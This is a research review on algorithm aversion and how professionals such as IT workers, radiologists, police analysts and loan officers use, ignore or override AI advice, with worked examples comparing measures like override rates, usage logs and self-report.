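Experience makes people better at spotting bad advice but also more inclined to reject good advice. Allen and Choudhury tested the combined effect in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*. They expected the ability to judge advice to grow quickly at first and then level off, as skills generally do, while aversion kept growing. If so, the benefit of an algorithm would rise with experience up to a point and then fall.

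Allen and Choudhury studied corporate IT support workers, who resolve "tickets", the technical problems that employees report. Each worker handled some tickets in the usual way and others with a machine-learning tool that listed the most likely solutions. The researchers compared the share of tickets that each worker resolved with and without the tool.

As predicted, the benefit peaked at moderate experience, and only workers in that group resolved significantly more tickets with the tool than without it. Logs of individual tickets showed that both the least and the most experienced workers tended to ignore correct advice. The novices mostly lacked the knowledge to assess and use the tool's suggestions. The veterans had that knowledge, but they believed they understood the company's complicated systems better than the tool did, and felt more accountable for anything that went wrong if they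 followed its advice.

An override rate would not distinguish novices from veterans, although they need different remedies. Training might help a novice recognize a good suggestion, but it would do little for a veteran who already recognizes one and doesn't want to be held responsible for its side effects.

Experience was not randomly assigned, so veterans may also have differed from novices in their duties or in the systems they looked after. Still, the pattern fits the behavior of the experienced recruiters and of the national security forecasters in Logg and colleagues' experiment, who discounted all advice. Experienced people seem to override algorithms more. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and whether they can tell when it is.

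Experts' resistance may also depend on the content of the advice. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combines two randomized experiments with a field study and interviews in financial technology, where experts assess investments using both explicit criteria and tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge. Their willingness to accept its advice varied with what it advised, and a single average for experts would hide that variation.

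### Mistakes in repeated decisions

Dietvorst and colleagues attributed algorithm aversion to people forgiving mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by algorithms. Their participants made a single binding choice, whereas people at work face the same choice repeatedly.

People with diabetes who take insulin are in that position, because they have to choose doses repeatedly and their blood sugar soon shows whether a dose was a mistake. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin, Kim and Tong (2026) used records of 221,000 dosing decisions to see how patients' use of an algorithm changed after a mistake.

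In the records, patients reduced their use of the algorithm less after a bad dose from it than they increased their use after a bad dose of their own. If they were less forgiving of the algorithm than of themselves, the reduction should have been the larger change.

Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, these patients had experience of the task, made the decision repeatedly and had their own health at stake. Records of insulin doses cannot show which of these differences mattered. Nor can they rule out that patients set their own dose on unusual days, such as when they are ill or have exercised hard, and go back to the algorithm the next day out of habit. Mistakes are more likely on unusual days, so a return to the algorithm could look like a reaction to the mistake even if the patient would have returned anyway.

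In the paper's controlled laboratory experiment, Lin and colleagues compared one-shot with repeated decisions. People's reactions to mistakes favored the human when they decided once, as in the 2015 studies, but favored the algorithm when they decided repeatedly, as in the insulin records. Repetition was therefore enough to reverse the result, without professional training or a threat to anyone's health.

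One plausible reason is that when a choice is repeated, each decision commits people to little, since a patient who tries the algorithm for one dose can drop it at the next. Repetition also gives people many chances to discover that their own judgment is no better than the algorithm's.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Imagine a patient who sticks with one source of doses until it produces a bad result, and then sometimes switches to the other. In the long run:

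share of doses from the algorithm = a / (a + b)

Here a is the chance, at each dose, of switching from one's own judgment to the algorithm, and b is the chance of switching back. Suppose the patient's judgment and the algorithm each fail one time in five, and the patient switches after 20% of their own failures but only 10% of the algorithm's. Then a is 4%, b is 2%, and the algorithm ends up providing two thirds of the doses. If the two switching rates are reversed, its share falls to one third.

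If this patient has the same bias toward their own judgment but the algorithm fails half as often, a and b both become 2%, and the algorithm provides half the doses. A better algorithm can therefore bring a biased user back, because the user has fewer reasons to leave it and their own mistakes still give them reasons to return.

The same formula shows why a reaction that favors the algorithm doesn't guarantee heavy use. A patient who rarely makes mistakes has few occasions to switch to it and may use it for only a minority of doses.

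Lin and colleagues conclude that feedback on performance is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion, and that it may increase use over repeated interactions. Their conclusion is persuasive for decisions that people make often and can revise, but weaker for one-shot decisions, where their own experiment found the original pattern. Organizations make both kinds of decision. A hospital board that watches a demonstration, sees the software miss a tumor and then votes on a five-year contract is in a similar position to Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. A radiologist who has the software available for every scan is more like the insulin patients. Feedback could therefore discourage an organization from adopting a tool that its staff would have come to use.

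Insulin dosing is also an unusually favorable setting for learning, because feedback comes far sooner than it does in lending, for example.

People can draw the wrong conclusion about an algorithm even when they get frequent feedback. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered experiments with 1,351 paid participants. In the first, experienced participants gave advice about which option to choose, and they tended to favor the one that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Suppose an algorithm does better than a worker's judgment by one point on each of nine days, then worse by 15 points on the tenth. The algorithm is now six points behind overall, but the worker has seen it do better nine times out of ten. People with this bias would come to rely too much on an algorithm that occasionally fails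 badly, and too little on one that prevents rare disasters.

### Drivers who watch other drivers

Repeated use does not always make people rely more on the algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* examines what happened when a large ride-hailing platform introduced an algorithm that recommended locations to its drivers. The drivers were experienced, made the same kind of decision all day and had their own earnings at stake.

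Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their past experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something different.

Both reactions could be sensible. A driver who has waited outside the same station every Friday evening may know something that the algorithm does not. Other drivers' choices are also informative, although they can mislead if the drivers are all copying one another. The paper also notes that algorithms built to improve a whole system can create conflicting incentives. A platform might send a driver to a neglected district to shorten passenger waits overall, even if that driver would earn more downtown. A driver who refused to go would be overriding the algorithm, but this would not be algorithm aversion, because the advice was worse for the driver. An experimenter who pays everyone for accuracy removes this conflict,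 because participants then benefit from the same outcome the algorithm is designed to produce.

The influence of other drivers is harder to reproduce, because participants in advice experiments usually decide alone.

### How to measure a changing reaction

A short experiment can mislead, even with professional participants and a realistic task, if people's reactions to an algorithm change with use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that users' behavior would change during the trial.

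They propose estimating four separate effects. Suppose that doctors who have never had an AI tool diagnose 70 cases in 100 correctly. On the same day, doctors using it for the first time get 80 right, doctors who have used it for months get 73, and doctors who lose it that day after months of use get 66.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | +10 |
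| Habituation | Long use with first use | −7 |
| Global | Long use with no use | +3 |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after long use with never having had it | −4 |

The global effect, which a hospital will experience in the long run, is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-session experiment measures only the immediate effect. In this example, it would overstate the benefit more than threefold and miss the loss of skill.

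To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some doctors use the tool throughout and others never use it. A third group would start using it and a fourth would stop, both on staggered dates. On any given day, the researchers could compare doctors with different histories of using the tool.

Many trials instead randomize case by case, showing the tool's advice on some cases and hiding it on others. Habits carry over between cases, so a doctor who has grown dependent on the tool may do worse when it is hidden, which makes the tool look more helpful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates when, over time, users defer more to the tool, ignore more of its alerts or learn when to trust it.

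Their proposal assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, though many companies update their software often. It also assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the tool, which is doubtful if workers copy one another as the ride-hailing drivers did. Researchers could randomize whole departments instead of individuals, but they would need many more people.

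### What better experiments leave out

Experiments that used professionals and recorded their effort have produced several behaviors that once seemed peculiar to workplaces. Recruiters accepted recommendations with little scrutiny, and veteran IT workers rejected correct advice. Having participants make many decisions instead of one also removed much of the apparent conflict between the 2015 studies and the insulin records. These parts of the disagreement came from how researchers designed their experiments, and better designs can resolve them.

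Stakes have explained less so far. Describing a decision as grave made students warier of the algorithm, but insulin patients, whose own health was at risk, were comparatively forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes. Because the patients also had more practice, this comparison can't isolate the effect of stakes. Doing so would take an experiment that varies only what participants stand to lose.

Not opening the tool at all is still the hardest behavior to reproduce in an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists the AI's predictions, and Allen and Choudhury assigned workers tickets to resolve with the tool. In a hospital, a radiologist may have to start a separate program while unread scans pile up. Weight of advice can't measure whether people skip that step, because it can be calculated only for people who have seen the advice. Experimenters could make participants spend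 time to consult the algorithm, or have them explain their decision to a supervisor, but they first need to know which of these pressures matter in a particular workplace. Allen and Choudhury, for example, learned of the IT workers' sense of accountability mainly by interviewing them after the experiment.

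## What do ethnographers see when an algorithm enters a workplace?

Experimenters can learn a good deal about which pressures matter at work from ethnographers, who spend months watching people there. Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months, starting in January 2019, at a teaching hospital they call Urbanside, in a large US city. They followed 40 radiologists in three departments, each with its own AI tool. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another breast cancer, and the third assessed whether children's bones were maturing normally. The researchers observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and did 33 interviews.

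Radiologists mostly read scans in silence, but those at Urbanside also taught, so they often explained their reasoning aloud to students and trainees. This let the researchers write down doubts and changes of mind that might never appear in a patient's report. The researchers also watched radiologists work without the tools, for example during technical failures.

The hospital's procedure happened to match that of a judge-advisor experiment, because radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's result. In the lung and breast departments, one click displayed the result. The bone-age tool required no click, because it entered its answer in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case. Reluctance to open the tool was not the problem here, since all the radiologists routinely opened the results and would all have been counted as users.

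### One lung scan

A CT scan of the chest is a stack of cross-sections. The radiologist searches it for nodules, small white circles that may be cancer. The scan can also show hundreds of similar circles that are normal tissue or bone. Urbanside's radiologists scrolled quickly through slices five millimeters thick, then more carefully through one-millimeter slices. A circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that disappears abruptly may be a nodule. Ribs can hide a nodule, and the image blurs if the patient doesn't breathe in deeply. One radiologist, Dr. E, asked aloud, "Am I hallucinating a nodule?"

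In one case, Dr. T finished this search and formed a judgment before opening the AI's results. The tool had marked three places that he had not flagged, with no explanation. Puzzled, he went back to each place and tried to work out what the tool had detected and how it related to his own view. He rejected one mark and added the other two to his findings.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices". The lung radiologists zoomed in on a marked area, scrolled through the tissue around it, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. They did this routinely because the tool's results differed from their own in most of the cases the researchers observed, usually because it had marked something extra.

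A trial-by-trial record of Dr. T's case would show that he accepted two of three suggestions, but not the renewed search that led him to accept them. The search could also matter when the report stayed the same. Dr. F checked two unexpected marks, recognized them as normal bone protruding into the image and rejected both. Radiologists who overruled the tool in this way felt more confident in their final diagnosis, but weight of advice does not measure that confidence.

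Long observation also showed how much the department had come to value the tool. One afternoon, the AI's results failed to load for a scan that Dr. V was reading. She messaged a technician, then called, and read another patient's scan while she waited. When she learned the service was down, she scrolled through the first scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. An experimenter would probably discard a trial in which the advice never appeared, but the outage revealed more about Dr. V's attachment to the tool than many ordinary cases would.

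### Breast images and bone age

Each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes per patient. The AI marked suspicious places on the mammogram with a star, a triangle or a plus sign, depending on the type of abnormality. Here too, its results usually differed from the radiologist's, mostly because it marked additional places. The radiologists tended to look briefly at the marks and move on, which Dr. G called "blowing it off". Dr. K described the tool as "just another step for me to do".

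The radiologists also gave little weight to a missing mark. A radiologist who was worried about an area could not decide against a biopsy just because the software considered the area normal, according to Dr. I. The software's extra marks rarely alarmed the radiologists either, so it had little chance of changing a diagnosis.

According to Lebovitz and colleagues, the US government required insurers in 2003 to reimburse the use of AI in breast cancer screening, and many breast imaging centers bought such tools as a result. The department's ownership of the tool is therefore weak evidence that its radiologists found it useful.

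Bone age looked like a better task for software. The radiologist compares an x-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The result helps doctors decide whether to treat a child with growth hormone. Dr. N expected the AI to do well because "it's just pattern recognition". Published studies reported that the AI matched radiologists' judgments in over 95% of test cases. But at Urbanside, its answer roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases.

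These two figures can both be right. The published studies counted agreement on whether a child's development was normal or abnormal, whereas Urbanside's radiologists compared the bone ages themselves. If a radiologist gives an age of nine years and the software gives ten, they disagree about the age, but both ages may count as normal for that child. A hospital that bought the tool because of the 95% figure would not have expected its staff to face so many discrepancies.

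The AI also gave ages in years and months, such as 11 years 8 months, although the radiologists worked in whole years. Dr. D said she would not know how to justify such an answer if someone asked. In one case, she judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, but the AI's estimate was close to 10. To find out why, she could only look again at the same x-ray and textbook images. She found nothing new and kept her original judgment.

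Dr. D's weight of advice was zero, the same as it would have been for a radiologist who dismissed the result at a glance. But she had wanted to understand the result and had no way to do so, so telling her to take the AI more seriously would not have helped.

### Engaged and unengaged use

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's practice "engaged augmentation", meaning that professionals relate the AI's result to their own reasoning and are willing to change their minds. Overruling the AI for a reason counts as engagement. In the other two departments, professionals opened the results but did not integrate them into their judgments. The researchers call this unengaged "augmentation", with the second word in quotation marks because they doubt that the AI was adding anything.

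Unengaged use includes both ignoring an AI result and accepting it without reflection. The breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the AI, and none of the cases in the paper shows a radiologist accepting a result blindly.

The paper's argument that unengaged use is essentially automation holds for a radiologist who signs whatever the software produces, but not for one who ignores the software and makes the diagnosis without its help. Ignoring the bone-age tool could be hard to tell apart from deferring to it, because a radiologist who was too busy to edit the draft report would end up accepting the AI's answer.

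Engaged and unengaged use can also be hard to tell apart in a single case. Dr. F spent little time on the two marks he rejected, and breast radiologists sometimes had good reasons for their quick dismissals. Dr. Z, for example, disregarded a mark because the same mass had appeared in images from a couple of years earlier. The difference is clearer over many cases, since the lung radiologists regularly revised their judgments after seeing the AI's results and the others rarely did.

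Engaged use does not necessarily produce better diagnoses, either. If most of the extra marks on mammograms were false alarms, dismissing them quickly may have been a sensible use of three minutes. The researchers could not tell whether it was, because they lacked full information on the patients' outcomes.

### Why similar tools led to different use

The radiologists' attitudes do not explain the difference. All three departments were positive about adopting new technology, including AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. The tools were also similar in that all three used neural networks, had good published results and gave no explanation for their answers. A survey of attitudes before installation would probably have predicted similar use in every department.

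Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three conditions affect whether professionals invest in checking an AI's results:

| Department | Did the AI reduce doubt? | Time available | Means of checking a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Yes, radiologists feared missing nodules and the AI found some they had missed | Heavy workload, but they thought the extra time worthwhile | Hundreds of places to compare across thick and thin slices, contrast settings, earlier scans |
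| Breast | Seldom, the hardest question was whether an abnormality was malignant, and unexplained marks did not settle it | Under three minutes per patient on average | Eight images, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound |
| Bone age | No, radiologists had felt fairly sure until they saw the AI's answer | Seven or eight assessments among 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day | One x-ray and a textbook |

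Three departments are too few to separate these conditions. The breast radiologists had more images than the bone-age radiologists but very little time, so a shortage of either time or evidence may be enough to keep radiologists from engaging with the AI. But the AI did little to reduce doubt in either department, and that alone could account for the result. The lung radiologists' willingness to spend extra time may have resulted from finding the tool useful, as well as leading them to keep using it.

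Better explanations from the software might help in some of these situations. The bone-age radiologists, for instance, wondered whether the AI was using the wrist bones, which some of them considered less informative than the fingers. Software could have highlighted the parts of the x-ray that most influenced the answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature. A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought explanations unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well, but these radiologists' behavior suggests otherwise. In the breast department, however, an explanation would have added to what radiologists had to read in under three minutes.

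Checking the AI also took time in cases that had previously been simple. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), a field study of three radiology sections, reported that AI tools could make routine decisions nonroutine by introducing ambiguity that the radiologists then had to resolve. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may therefore discourage its staff from using it carefully.

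These were 2019 systems, and they did not change during the fieldwork. How often they disagreed with radiologists, or raised what the radiologists considered false alarms, is weak evidence of how accurate current tools are. Radiologists in the breast department would probably trust a more accurate tool more, but someone in Dr. D's position would still need a way to check an answer that differed from her own.

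### Police managers who relied on interpreters

Urbanside's radiologists saw the software's output themselves, but local managers in the Dutch police, who were supposed to use crime predictions, relied on intelligence officers to make sense of them. For *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) followed these officers for 31 months. The officers had previously done low-status work searching police databases.

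The software displayed predictions of crimes such as burglary as colored squares on a map. At first, the intelligence officers just passed these predictions on to the managers, which the researchers call the "messenger" role. To prepare the weekly list, the officers had to select a time slot from a menu 168 times, and the managers found the result too long and vague to use.

The officers then tried to become "interpreters". They asked the data scientists why particular squares had turned red, but got only a general list of the variables in the model. So they searched police records for possible reasons and asked patrol officers what information would help them. They cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five, removed predictions they found implausible and added details such as outdated locks or possible suspects. The managers liked the new version and began inviting the officers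 to present their advice at management meetings.

Finally, as "curators", the officers replaced the predictions with their own judgments. They had a spreadsheet tool built to analyze past crimes. It could not make predictions, but they could follow its calculations. They sometimes compared their conclusions with the algorithm's map afterwards. The managers received a short recommendation on a single slide and usually followed it. They did not know that it now came from the officers' judgments instead of the algorithm's predictions.

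A study that only measured how often these managers followed the advice would have made them seem to rely on the algorithm, when they were increasingly relying on the intelligence officers. A questionnaire would not have corrected this mistake, because the managers themselves believed that the algorithm was guiding police work. When burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, they gave the algorithm much of the credit, although the fall could have had other causes.

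The intelligence officers had no initial dislike of algorithms and at first reported every prediction. They lost confidence after repeated attempts to understand the predictions and unhelpful exchanges with the data scientists. When they said the software was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the area was for parking. The study shows that the same people can move from passing on an algorithm's advice to discarding it without their managers noticing, though it cannot show whether the advice they substituted was more accurate.

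### Generative AI and the expanding job

Generative AI often gives workers a draft to edit, rather than a score or a mark on a scan. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* reports interviews with doctors about software that drafts notes of their consultations. The doctors were largely positive about its effect on their workload but mostly negative about the notes' accuracy and style, particularly their length and the editing they required. The interviews record the doctors' impressions of this trade-off, but include no observer's account of how much editing they did.

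*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) found that generative AI affected more than how people handled individual drafts. Its initial findings come from eight months of ethnography at a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye regularly observed people at work and attended their meetings, and the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews.

Employees who used AI often did more work without being asked. They took on tasks that they would previously have left to someone else or not attempted. They worked through what had been pauses, sending prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, for example by running AI processes in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

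At the technology company, the tool changed which tasks people attempted and when they worked, whereas people in Urbanside's breast department opened a tool that changed little about their decisions. An experiment that assigned everyone the same task and measured how they used the AI's draft would miss the change at the technology company, because the experimenter would already have decided what each participant's job was.

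Observing people over time also showed that they could feel differently about individual tasks than about the job as a whole. In an interview with Counts, Ye said that employees described momentum and feeling more capable while they were prompting and experimenting. When they reflected on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. A researcher who asked for a rating after each task could therefore get favorable answers from someone who was finding the job harder to sustain.

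The research is still in progress and covers one company, where employees had broad access to AI tools. It had no comparison group without the tools, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the heavier workload. But employees said they took on tasks because AI made them possible, and researchers observed how they fitted those tasks into the day, so the tools are plausibly part of the explanation.

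## Do weight of advice, override rates, usage logs and self-report measure the same thing?

The breast radiologists at Urbanside would appear as constant users in a software log, which records how often they open the tool, but as people who ignore advice in a judge-advisor experiment, which measures whether they change their minds. Some of the conflict between laboratory and workplace findings comes from treating these measures as equivalent.

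### One hundred loan applications

Suppose a bank's loan officers judge 100 applications. They make an initial decision to approve or refuse each one, then open the software's recommendation. The recommendation matches their initial decision in 80 cases. In the other 20, they switch to the recommendation 5 times and keep their own decision 15 times.

| Measure | Result | Data needed | What it misses |
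|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rate | 100% | A log of when staff open the tool | Whether the recommendation had any effect |
| Final agreement | 85% | Recommendations and final decisions | Whether staff would have decided the same way anyway |
| Override rate | 15% | Recommendations and final decisions | Whether staff considered the recommendation before departing from it |
| Switch fraction | 25% | First judgments, recommendations and final decisions | How often staff open the tool, and how often it differs from their view |
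| Share of decisions changed | 5% | First judgments and final decisions for all cases, opened or not | Whether the changes were improvements |

Weight of advice is meant for numerical estimates. Here the officers either switch completely or not at all, so their weight of advice would average 0.25 over the 20 disagreements and be undefined for the other 80 cases.

The officers' decisions matched the software's recommendations in 85% of cases, but the software changed only one decision in 20. Agreement was high mainly because the officers would have made the recommended decision in 80% of cases without opening the tool.

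An override log cannot distinguish these possibilities. The same 85% could come from officers who at first disagreed with the software in all 100 cases and then followed its recommendation in 85. To tell the difference, the bank needs to know what the officers thought before they saw the recommendation.

Experimenters usually record a person's first judgment before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI, and 20 of them did this. Most company logs have no field for a first judgment, and in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

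A bank could still estimate the 5% by hiding the recommendation in a random half of cases and comparing how often officers' decisions match it in each half. In this example, 80% would match in the hidden cases and 85% in the others, and the five-point difference is the share of decisions that the recommendation changed. The estimate assumes that seeing a recommendation never pushes an officer away from it, and that officers who are used to the software judge the hidden cases as they would if they had never used it.

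### From opening the tool to changing a decision

Now suppose the officers open the tool in only 60 of the 100 cases, and the other rates stay the same. The recommendation matches their first judgment in 48 of those 60 cases and differs in 12. They switch in 3 of the 12, so the tool changes 3% of all decisions.

The general rule is:

share of decisions changed = chance that staff open the tool × chance that its recommendation differs from their first judgment × chance that they then switch

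If the tool is always open, this is 1 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If it is open in 60 of 100 cases, this is 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.03. The rates multiply because each applies only to the cases left by the previous step, so 60/100 × 12/60 × 3/12 = 3/100.

The override rate rises only from 15% to 17%, although the software's influence has fallen by two fifths. The software also produces recommendations for the 40 unopened cases, and about 8 of these will differ from what the officers decide. These count as overrides, along with the 9 recommendations that officers saw and rejected. Nearly half of the overrides would therefore come from officers who had not looked at the recommendation, so asking them what was wrong with it would be pointless.

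In most advice-taking experiments, every participant sees the advice. The experiments then measure how often people switch to it or, for numerical estimates, how far they move toward it, which is called the weight of advice. Usage logs measure how often people open the tool. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that eight months after Penda Health introduced an AI consultation tool for its clinicians in Kenya, 47% of visits included at least one recorded use. If those clinicians had disagreed with the tool and switched to its advice as often as participants in such an experiment, the tool would have changed fewer than half as many decisions.

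The share of decisions that software changes also depends on how often it disagrees with its users, which researchers who study trust tend to overlook. If the bank's software improved until it differed from the officers in only 10 of 100 cases, and the officers came to trust it enough to switch in half of those, it would still change 5% of decisions. A low share of changed decisions is therefore not evidence of aversion.

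### Choosing to consult

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an organization's decision to install a tool, a worker's voluntary choice to consult it consistently, and reliance, which it defines as the rate at which people replace their first judgment with the AI's output. Reliance in this sense presupposes that people consult the tool.

The 16 interview participants, all in the United States, worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had studied people who did. They said AI tools for finding and sorting documents were common in journalism, law and the public sector. Similar tools could help clinicians review a patient's history, but participants said clinicians seldom used them.

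Some reasons concerned the work itself. Journalists often cover subjects outside their expertise, whereas clinicians tend to trust their own judgment and already have established tools such as risk scores. Mistakes are also easier to catch in some jobs. A public health worker explained that when an AI tool suggests a faulty spreadsheet formula, the formula doesn't work. These considerations affect people before they see any recommendation. The interviews include only two people from law and no usage records, so they are better evidence of why people consult a tool than of how often.

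Experimenters can measure how often people consult advice by making them do something to get it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 participants made forecasts for an imaginary city. When a personal AI's advice appeared automatically and was the only advice, they gave it a fitted weight of 0.55. In later rounds, another AI's advice stayed on the screen, and participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten.

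The longer codes always came later and with different forecasting tasks, so their length may not account for the whole decline. Many participants also tried to reveal the advice but failed. In the hardest version, with a ten-character code and eight seconds, 31 of 58 attempts failed, and a log of successful openings would count all 31 as non-use.

The averages also don't show how much people differed. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 29 participants obtained the advice both times, 28 never did, and 12 did once. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it each time, about 34 would have done so exactly once. Similarly, if a workplace log shows that staff open a tool in half of all cases, some staff may be using it nearly every time and others almost never.

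### Why rates from different studies do not multiply safely

A workplace log can give the chance that someone opens the tool, and an experiment can give the chance that someone switches to its advice. Multiplying the two gives a wrong estimate of how often workers follow the tool if the people who open it are also the most willing to follow it.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 participants could request AI advice on four occasions. They did so 81% of the time, though 16 never did. Those with more confidence in the AI were more likely to request its advice and to submit a plan that resembled it, while those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to do either.

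Suppose half the bank's officers always open the tool and switch in 40% of disagreements. The other half never open it, but would switch in 10% if they did. An experiment that showed everyone the recommendation would find a switch fraction of 25%. Combining that figure with the bank's log gives 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 2.5% of decisions changed. The true figure is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 4%.

Whether staff open a tool also depends on the case. Some of Penda Health's clinicians skipped the tool when they felt confident about a patient's complaint. If staff mainly open a tool for difficult cases, its recommendation will probably differ from their first judgment more often than in a random sample of cases. The three-part product is therefore correct only if its disagreement and switching rates come from the cases in which staff open the tool.

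### What people report about their own use

When logs are missing, researchers ask people how much they use a tool. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) analyzed answers from 2,989 engineers at one company about an AI coding assistant. The researchers considered using records of how often engineers accepted the assistant's suggestions, but could not reliably obtain them for everyone.

Ballard, Kessler and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring differences in the use of the statin choice decision aid*, compared survey answers with usage logs for two tools at the Mayo Clinic. The tools help clinicians discuss treatment with patients, one for statins and one for diabetes drugs. In the survey, 81% said they routinely used the statin tool and 28% the diabetes tool. According to the logs, only 62% and 15% of the same respondents had opened them at least once in the year around the survey. Those who opened the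 statin tool did so about 14 times each on average over the year, which is few for "routine" use.

But the logs counted only clicks on a link in the patient record, and both tools also had their own websites. Nearly half the clinicians said they did not know about the link to the statin tool. Some may well have opened the tool another way, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap.

Self-report can also err in the other direction. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared reported with logged use of phones, social media and other digital media. In 49 comparisons of averages, people over-reported in 23, under-reported in 23, and came within 5% of the log in the other three. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so self-reports were also a poor guide to who used a device most. Brief, frequent actions mixed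 with other activities are hard to remember and count, and many people use AI at work in this way. Logs have errors too, such as recording a program running in the background as active use.

Some people may also have a reason to misreport. In *Underreporting of AI use*, 338 university students put their peers' AI use about 30 percentage points higher than their own. KQED notes that they could have been hiding their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that the bias might reverse in workplaces where employers want staff to use AI, and Alex Imas, one of the study's researchers, agreed that context matters. An employee survey could therefore overstate use in a company that rewards it and understate it in one that discourages it, even if actual use is the same.

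People may be better at reporting how much they use a tool than how they use it. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers from 24 people with chat histories from a separately analyzed group of 24. The time spent per session was similar. But the survey respondents more often described writing paragraph-length prompts, while the histories contained many more single-line prompts. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. The groups were small and individual answers weren't linked to individual histories, so the two sets of people may have used ChatGPT differently. Respondents may also have left out quick one-line questions because these are easy to forget.

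### When switching is a mistake

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers cannot assess this only by measuring whether advice changed a decision.

Return to the officers who open the tool in all 100 cases, and suppose that the bank knows the correct decision in each, which real banks seldom do. Of the 80 cases where officers and software agree, both are right in 76. Of the 20 disagreements, the software is right in 12 and the officers in 8. Working alone, the officers would make 84 correct decisions and the software 88. What happens when they work together depends on which 5 cases the officers switch in:

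| | All 5 switches are to correct advice | All 5 switches are to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officers switch when the software is right | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Officers keep their view when they are right | 8 of 8 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Correct final decisions | 89 | 79 |

The usage rate, override rate and switch fraction are identical in both columns, but one group of officers does better with the software than either the officers or the software alone, and the other does worse than both.

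*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls the percentages in the first two rows relative positive AI reliance and relative positive self-reliance. An organization needs both, because persuading officers to accept every recommendation would raise the first to 100% and lower the second to zero. Officers would then make 88 correct decisions, one fewer than the discerning officers, who accept only a quarter of the recommendations they disagree with.

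Researchers have not settled on terms for these mistakes. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's review divides harmful switches by all disagreements, which gives 5 of 20, or 25%, for the officers in the right-hand column. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides the same switches by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which gives 5 of 8, or 63%. An older approach calculates the share of all wrong recommendations that match the final decision. This includes the 4 cases in which the officers had already made the same mistake, and gives 9 of 12, or 75%.

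Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme in which even switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "beneficial over-reliance". Two papers that report different rates of over-reliance may therefore have observed the same behavior, and a reader can compare the rates only after checking the denominator each paper used.

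## How can an organization adopt an algorithm that its staff barely use?

A bank can benefit from buying lending software that its officers seldom open, for reasons Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organizations depend on outsiders such as regulators, investors and courts, who often cannot judge the quality of the work and look instead for recognized signs of good management, such as a safety department, licensed professionals or modern technology. An organization with these signs gains legitimacy, meaning outsiders accept it as proper and continue to support it, even if the signs don't improve its work.

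The sociologists Meyer and Rowan were mostly thinking of things like personnel departments and economic forecasts, but their examples of accepted techniques include data processing. Using such a technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". A company's economic analyses can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them. If a plan fails, managers can cite the analyses as evidence that they were careful.

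### From purchase to unchanged practice

An organization can publicly keep a technique, such as an algorithm, while letting staff work as the job requires. Meyer and Rowan called this stable arrangement decoupling. They saw two obstacles to making staff use the technique. Accepted techniques are general and often suit particular cases badly, so enforcing them would get in the way of the work. Close inspection would also put the poor fit on record. But the organization would lose outside support if it refused the technique or admitted that nobody uses it.

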